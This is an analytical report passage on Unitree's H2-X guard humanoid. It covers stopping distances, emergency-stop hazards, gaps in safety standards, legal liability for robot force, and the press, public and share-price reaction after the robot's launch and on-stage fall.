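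Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot reacts within 0.1 seconds. If the robot is moving at 3 metres per second and needs half a second and 75 cm to stop, it must begin stopping when the person is 2 metres away. If it is moving at 1 metre per second and stops in 0.2 seconds and 10 cm, about 70 cm is enough.

But a guard can't keep this distance from its owner, because it has to be within about an arm's length of them to block a knife. If it waits 3 metres away, it has to cover about 2.3 metres to get within reach. That takes roughly 0.8 seconds at 3 metres per second, even if it reaches that speed instantly. In the same time, an attacker running at 5 metres per second covers about 4 metres.

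The car rescue has the same problem, because the helper who pulls the victim out can hardly stay two metres away from the robot.

Unitree may have intended the advice only for the stunts, and a robot could use different limits for different jobs. It could walk slowly beside its owner with weak, soft joints and switch to full strength in an emergency. That would make everyday use safer. But in an emergency, the robot would be at its fastest and strongest just when it was closest to the person it should protect, and a false alarm would also switch it to full strength.

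### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Pressing the red button on a factory robot arm cuts the power. Brakes then lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is because its base is bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot, however, needs its motors to stay upright. Without power or brakes, its knees fold, and its centre of mass can drop 70 cm in about 0.4 seconds. ISO defines this kind of robot as one that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

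Pressing the button while an H2-X stands over a child could therefore drop a robot of about 70 kg onto the child. In the car rescue, the front of the car would also come down.

Locking the joints with brakes keeps a robot's legs from folding, but the robot still tips over if its centre of mass is not above its feet, which may well be the case around the middle of a step. If the robot is in the middle of a flip, no kind of stop can keep it from coming down.

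A better method is to make the robot kneel or sit before cutting the power. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, while cutting the power at once is category 0. Kneeling might take a second or two, during which the robot can still hit somebody, and it requires working balance software. If that software caused the emergency, a separate safety system has to take over. In the worst case, a controlled fall like those in Meng and colleagues' tests may be the least harmful option.

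Operators can't always stop a robot during a show. After the Linyi accident, an employee of the rental company said that a robot couldn't stop its routine in time once it had received a command. Zhou Di said that some operators don't know how to use the emergency stop or have put it out of easy reach.

If bystanders can easily reach a guard robot's stop button, an attacker can also use it to disable the robot. A button that only the owner can operate prevents this, but then nobody else can stop the robot if it is hurting the owner.

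### Safety standards and where they apply

No published international safety standard appears to fit a two-legged robot that guards people in public. The closest candidates each leave out part of the job:

| Standard or law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Published, voluntary |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | Published, voluntary |
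| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| China's guidelines and standard system of 2026 | Humanoid robots in general | Published in February 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the European Union | In force, but most duties apply only from 20 January 2027 |

Of the safety standards, **ISO 13482** comes closest to covering a robot in the home. It deals with hazards such as collisions and loss of stability. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, which do household tasks, help people move around, or carry them. It excludes military robots and robots that exercise public force, such as police robots. A private bodyguard robot doesn't clearly fall under that exclusion, but it isn't obviously a personal care robot either. A later revision widens the scope to service robots in general.

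ISO 25785-1 addresses the balance problem directly. In its proposal for the project, ISO argued that existing standards left a gap because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in factories. The new standard would fill that gap in workplaces where the owner keeps the public out or restricts access. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to the project page for *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* from DIN, the German standards body.

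Living rooms and streets are not such workplaces. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are fully controlled by an operator. If Unitree steered the H2-X by remote control in the video, the standard would not cover a robot used that way, even in a factory.

The 2025 edition of the industrial standard doesn't cover guard robots in places open to the public either, since it excludes service robots there, as well as law enforcement and consumer products (ISO, 2025).

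All these standards aim to keep robots from hurting people, but a guard robot that strikes attackers is meant to hurt them. A pain limit of 280 newtons makes sense for its contact with the owner but would make its kicks useless. A standard for such a robot would have to define when it may exceed that limit, which is partly a legal question.

**China's rules** are more general so far. In February 2026 the country published its first governance guidelines and standard system for humanoid robots, covering the whole industry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A standard system mainly lists the standards an industry needs, and the individual standards have to supply figures such as a safe viewing distance. In August, the manager of an amusement park complained to 中国新闻周刊 that operators still didn't know how to comply. His park voluntarily bans large, fast movements near children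 and assigns an operator and a safety guard to each show.

Beijing's economic development zone has begun testing firmer rules. Its trial approval scheme for commercial robot shows requires a safety officer and an electronic fence that keeps the robot within the performance area, 第一财经 reports. Hong Kong's Legislative Council discussed possible regulation in June, after the accident in Urumqi.

**The EU Machinery Regulation** is binding law. It entered into force in 2023 and replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, its maker must assess the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and protect the safety functions against tampering. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system that performs a safety function and can change its own behaviour. EU rules generally require an emergency stop, except on machines where it wouldn't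 reduce the risk. A maker of humanoids might try to use this exception, but a stop that makes the robot kneel first would probably satisfy regulators more easily.

### Guards, self-defence and rescue in law

Even a technically safe robot could not simply take over a human guard's legal role. China's regulation on security services, in effect since 2010, allows private guards to check identity documents at an entrance and patrol the premises. They should try to stop crimes there and call the police if they can't. They may not restrict anyone's freedom, search people or beat them.

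A guard must also be a Chinese citizen aged at least 18 and hold a certificate. Legally, an H2-X on patrol would therefore be equipment, like a camera or a baton, and the security company would remain responsible for how its staff used it.

Human guards can still defend themselves and others under Article 20 of China's Criminal Law, which lets a person use force against an unlawful attack in progress. Force that clearly goes beyond what is necessary and causes serious harm is punishable, except against violent crimes that seriously endanger someone's safety, such as murder or robbery. A robot can't be a defendant and so doesn't need this defence, but its owner and operator might.

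An operator who saw the knife and ordered the robot to push the man back would have a fairly ordinary self-defence case, because the operator judged the danger and used the robot to respond. If the robot acted autonomously, no person had judged whether an attack was in progress. The court would have to decide whether the owner's switching on the robot days earlier could count as self-defence.

Courts have faced a similar question with traps. In the American case *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a couple had set up a shotgun to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It hit a thief in the leg, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against the couple. The court held that owners can't do with a mechanical device what they would have no right to do in person. An American ruling doesn't bind a Chinese court, but the principle would suit robots well. A robot's kick could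 be lawful only if its owner could lawfully have delivered it in person, which would rule out kicking a child with a toy knife.

Article 184 of China's Civil Code protects people who voluntarily help in an emergency from liability if they injure the person they are helping. A passer-by who breaks a child's arm while pushing the child out of a car's path would normally not have to pay. It is unclear whether an H2-X's owner could rely on this protection, because the owner might be at home and unaware of the accident. If not, owners would have a reason to switch off the rescue function, which is probably the more useful half of what Unitree advertises.

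### Who would have to pay

The Xiangyang accident suggests how responsibility might be divided in China. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed by 第一财经, said that the company whose employee controlled the robot would be directly liable. The museum would be liable for part of the damage if it had neglected its duty to keep visitors safe, and could then reclaim the money from the company. Unitree would owe nothing unless evidence showed that the robot was defective.

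Applied to a guard robot, these principles give clear answers in some cases but not in others:

| Cause of the injury | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| An operator starts a kick while a child is too close | The operator's employer, and possibly the venue |
| A defective knee breaks and the robot falls on someone | The maker |
| The owner orders the robot to attack someone | The owner, who could also face prosecution |
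| The robot mistakes a toy knife for a real one | Unsettled: the maker if the software is defective, the owner or operator if they misused the robot |

In June 2026, Wang Jiangqiao, a judge at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined "layered liability" rules for harm caused by AI-powered robots (Li, 2026, *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*).

Software complicates the maker's liability. A person injured by a defective product in China doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But in a model case published in December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided that a generative AI service is not a product and that this rule doesn't apply to it, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). A robot's leg is clearly a product, and software installed at the factory most likely is too. An AI model that runs in the cloud and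 sends movements to the robot, like the system Wang Xingxing demonstrated in August, is harder to classify. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, avoids much of this uncertainty by counting software as a product.

Unitree could point to its warning if somebody stood within two metres of an H2-X and got hurt. This argument would be strong after a stunt show but much weaker if the injured person was the owner the robot was shielding, because Unitree had advertised that use.

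Security flaws could add another responsible party. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview by the Czech research institute CIIRC, explains that researchers have publicly documented several in Unitree's robots.

Insurance can ensure that a victim is paid while the other parties dispute who is responsible. The Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) describes a policy available in the city that covers damage to the robot, including from falls, and injuries to other people. An insurance employee told 第一财经 that such policies were still immature and that companies mostly negotiated the terms case by case. Insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on, and new models quickly make the existing data obsolete. Insurance for a robot that fights would be even harder to price than insurance for one that dances.

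An injured person's biggest obstacle may be proving what happened. After a car accident, Chinese traffic police issue a report that divides responsibility between the drivers. Robot accidents usually have no such neutral investigator, Luo said, so the victim has to go to court. The case could then depend on whether an operator, a fixed routine or the robot's own software chose the movement. The court could determine this from a tamper-proof log of commands, sensor readings and software versions, if the maker had to hand it over.

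## How the public, the press and investors reacted

Most comments that newspapers quoted after the H2-X launch were admiring, while those quoted after the robot fell were mixed. Unitree's shares rose sharply in the same week, but they had begun to recover before the launch, and other robot companies' shares rose too.

### Comments after the launch

Global Times reported that the topic "Unitree robot demonstrated lifting a car to rescue people" was trending on the Chinese social media platform Weibo on 22 October. Several users admired how quickly the robots had improved. One remembered that three years earlier "this thing could hardly stand steady" and was looking forward to the next Spring Festival Gala. Others hoped that the robot's strength and agility would one day help in real rescues. The most sceptical comment in the article was Darius Dawid's call for proof in the real world.

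The car lift also got the most attention abroad. The American technology blogger JerryRigEverything wrote that it beat selling popcorn, a dig at the Tesla robot that had served popcorn in a company restaurant. The post had 7,000 likes when the Chinese-language Global Times article quoted it on 23 October. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the American think tank Brookings Institution, noted more cautiously that the robot could lift a car to some extent. Some French users thought their shopkeepers could use such a guard during riots.

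The Chinese article oversold the stunt. It said the robot lifted a car and that cars usually weigh "several tonnes", although a family car weighs closer to one and a half tonnes and the robot raised only the front. But it also quoted Unitree's note about props and mentioned that some people were cautious about the lift.

### Comments after the fall

According to Bianews, a popular joke after the accident was "The guardian robot couldn't even guard itself". Global Times quoted more constructive comments from Weibo. A user called Nana thought the mishap was no reason to reject robotics, but that the motion algorithms and mechanical design could be improved. Another, Qiuyezhiyin, called for a stiffer structure. A third wanted stronger materials, more margin in the design and extensive testing. Global Times also reported the view that such failures are a natural part of technological progress,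 but quoted nobody who held it.

More testing is good advice whatever broke the leg. A stiffer structure might not help, because stiff legs make landings harder.

Shareholders argued about the fall on the stock forum of the financial site 东方财富网. 悟道的韭菜 (2026) mocked the idea of a rescue robot with a broken leg, asking who would be rescuing whom. 股友951015ng23 (2026) suspected that Unitree either hadn't taken the conference seriously or had missed the weakness in its earlier data, and considered either a big problem. Others defended the company. 股友9HC2687076 (2026) pointed out that self-driving cars also had many accidents early on. 好运清风徐来 (2026) complained that people amplifying the video were unwittingly serving as a weapon for the West.

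These quotations show that some people held these opinions, but not how common the opinions were. Three Weibo comments would be too few to show that even if someone had picked them at random. If all three agreed, the share of users with that opinion could still be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A random sample of about 400 would give the share to within 5 percentage points. But journalists don't choose comments at random, so quoting more of them wouldn't show how common an opinion was.

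Global Times, the main English-language source for the Weibo comments, is a state-run newspaper that has an interest in presenting Chinese technology favourably. It wrote that "most" Weibo users were amazed after the launch, but gave no count. None of the articles cites a poll or gives a view count for the trending topic. The 7,000 likes are the only measure of the reaction's scale, and some of the people who left them may simply have enjoyed the joke about popcorn.

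### Coverage in China and abroad

Nine articles from Chinese and foreign outlets show how the news spread:

| Outlet | Date | Launch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, state news agency, in English | 22 October | Yes | No |
| Global Times, state-run, in English | 22 October | Yes | No |
| 김, ETNews, South Korea | 22 October | Yes | No |
| Global Times, in Chinese | 23 October | Yes | No |
| Bianews, Chinese technology site | 24 October | Yes | Yes |
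| Guancha, Chinese news site | 24 October | Yes | Yes |
| TechWeb, Chinese technology site | 25 October | Yes | Yes |
| Global Times, in English | 25 October | Yes | Yes |
| Free Press Journal, India | 26 October | Yes | Not in its summary |

The state-run Global Times reported the fall a day later than Bianews and Guancha and in milder words. Its headline used the word "stumbles". Guancha and Bianews wrote in their headlines that a leg had broken off, and both stressed the contrast with the launch the day before. TechWeb's headline was the most neutral, reporting that a leg had come off and that Unitree had not yet responded.

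김's article appeared on the morning of 22 October, probably too early to include the fall. Free Press Journal published four days later, but its summary covers only the launch and the doubts about how Unitree controlled the robot. Readers abroad could easily have seen the car lift without hearing about the fall.

### The share price

Unitree's shares rose 20 percent on 23 October to 624 yuan, valuing the company at about 252 billion yuan. This was their first rise by the daily limit since the company went public in August, according to an article on the financial site 金融界. By mid-October, the shares had lost 63 percent of their peak value.

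| Date in 2026 | Share price in yuan |
|---|---|
| 19 August, first day of trading | 1,100 at the opening, 845 at the close |
| 15 October | 404.03 at the lowest |
| 23 October | 624 at the close |
| 26 October | 672 at the close |
| 10 November | 809 at the highest |
| 23 November | 651.89 before midday |
| 30 November | 818.25 in the early afternoon |
| 1 December | 747.12 at midday |

The Chinese market as a whole rose strongly on the day after the accident, contrary to Bianews's report that Unitree's shares had risen against the trend. An index of robot shares gained 4.1 percent, according to 金融界's *宇树科技封死首个20cm涨停* (2026), and several other companies also rose by their daily limit, according to 东方财富网's *宇树科技涨停 本周累计涨超46% 市值重返2500亿* (2026). Unitree still gained far more than the index, so the general rise explains only part of its jump.

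Financial media offered several explanations for the rise in Unitree's shares. TechWeb's *宇树科技20CM涨停 市值重回2500亿元* (2026) pointed to new consumption data from China's commerce ministry, which, according to 金融界, showed online sales of embodied-intelligence robots up 22.6 percent in the first three quarters. 金融界 also cited Wang Xingxing's speech in Hangzhou and a demonstration at the same conference, in which a G1 controlled by GPT-6 recognised a drawing, changed colours, washed its brush and continued the picture without prior training or a script. Other possible reasons were a rebound after the shares' long slide and robot news from Tesla, Nvidia and OpenAI. Neither of the two 金融界 articles mentions the H2-X.

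The timing doesn't suggest the launch was the main cause either. The shares gained 16 percent on 19 October, two days before the video appeared. 卢 (2026), in *宇树科技，股价大涨18%，市值重回2000亿元*, linked that rise to an upcoming Nvidia conference in Berlin. The reported gains imply that the shares rose only about 5 percent from 20 to 22 October, the three trading days that included the launch. The video may still have contributed to the jump on 23 October, but no one has shown that it did.

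News of the fall did not visibly hurt the shares either. They rose another 7.7 percent on Monday 26 October, the first trading day after the press reports. They might have risen more without those reports, because the American bank JPMorgan had published a very favourable assessment the day before. It raised its target price from 300 to 995 yuan, citing the technical progress shown in Hangzhou and how quickly the H2-X was introduced, according to 王 (2026), in *宇树科技股价一度大涨15.74%，市值直逼“浙股一哥”，发生了什么*.

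JPMorgan's assessment is the best evidence that the H2-X influenced professional opinion, although it came after the 20 percent jump. 王 doesn't report whether the bank took the fall into account. Earlier in October, JPMorgan had worried about growing competition, American export controls and a share price 46 times expected sales per share for 2027. The Japanese bank Nomura had set a price target of 370 yuan. Such different estimates within a few weeks show how uncertain the company's value is.

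The small number of shares on the market makes large price swings more likely. In November, investors could trade only 7.44 percent of Unitree's shares by value, 王 notes, and early shareholders can't sell another 229 million until August 2027. On 26 October, nearly 38 percent of the tradable shares changed hands, for about 7.5 billion yuan. These trades were worth less than 3 percent of the company's total value, but they set the share price used to value the whole company.

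Unitree urged caution in a notice that evening. *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元* (张, 2026) reports that its shares cost 465 times its earnings per share over the previous year, compared with an industry average of 39. The company warned that moving robots from laboratory demonstrations into real use still involved difficulties with perception, stable movement, data, and the coordination of software and hardware. It also said it had found no media reports that needed a response and could significantly affect the share price. The first press reports of the fall had appeared two days earlier, and the company evidently didn't consider them that important.

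### The shares since October

Since then, the share price has mostly followed company results and industry news. On 29 October, the shares opened more than 6 percent lower after Unitree reported a drop in quarterly profit, according to 中新经纬's *宇树科技，开盘大跌超6%* (2026). They recovered in November and reached twice their October low on the 10th, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026). The news that day was about HALO, a control system that Apple researchers had tested on Unitree's G1. HALO succeeded in an average of 91 percent of single-task tests in unfamiliar surroundings, 王 reports, but people still had to write instructions and design key poses for each new task.

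A week later, Unitree's shares fell by more than 10 percent during the day as humanoid robot stocks declined, according to *人形机器人概念震荡下挫 宇树科技跌超10%* (东方财富网, 2026). They had partly recovered by 23 November, when *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元* (卢, 2026) reported a rise of more than 10 percent.

On 30 November, the shares reached their highest price since the October low. The China Securities Journal linked the rise in robot shares to several pieces of news, including a new factory humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech that can work for up to eight hours at a time. Unitree's gain of almost 10 percent had nearly vanished by early afternoon, according to 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026).

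That same day, China announced export controls on some items related to legged robots. Unitree's shares were down 7.9 percent by midday on 1 December. *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？* (林, 2026) cites analysts who thought the controls might be the reason. That is plausible, because foreign customers provided more than 40 percent of Unitree's revenue in each of the three years before its listing. The shares still cost about 20 percent more than on 23 October, but about a third less than when they began trading.

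### Who buys humanoids

Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in Guancha. That was 432 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about 4,700 in the first half of 2025. About 17,000 of the 2026 robots, or 69 percent, went to research and education, performances and government data collection. In data collection, robots record movements and tasks that developers can use to train AI.

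That leaves about 7,700 robots for all other uses, including factory work, shop service and security. If these uses had the same share in the first half of 2025 as in the full year, they accounted for about 760 robots then and have since grown roughly tenfold.

In such a market, a spectacular video can be good advertising even if the robot isn't ready for the job it acts out. A company that puts on shows buys the robot for its kicks and flips. A laboratory wants strong motors and good balance for its own experiments, and a clean landing shows both within seconds. Neither buyer needs a robot that can recognise an attack. For data collection, steady hands matter more than flips.

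Unitree also competes for attention with a larger rival, AgiBot, which accounted for 44 percent of global humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited in 钛媒体's *人形机器人概念表现活跃，上纬新材涨超10%*.

Risking a robot on stage can pay off if it leads to even a few extra sales. Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, 张 reports, and shipped more than 5,500 of them, so each brought in at most about 158,000 yuan on average. If the company's overall gross margin of 60 percent also applies to humanoids, each additional sale earns roughly 95,000 yuan before research, marketing and other overheads. On these rough figures, just over two additional sales would cover the standard H2's list price of about 200,000 yuan, although an H2-X prototype probably costs more.

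The same publicity can also put off buyers such as event organisers, who can't easily continue a show after the robot loses a leg in front of the audience. A broken leg matters less to a laboratory, which can repair it and learn from the failure.

The market for home guard robots is less certain. The 22.6 percent growth in online robot sales is probably the closest available indicator of household demand. It is far below the growth in shipments, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because sales are measured in money and shipments in number of robots. Wang expects robots to find work in commercial services sooner than in homes or factories, according to Guancha.
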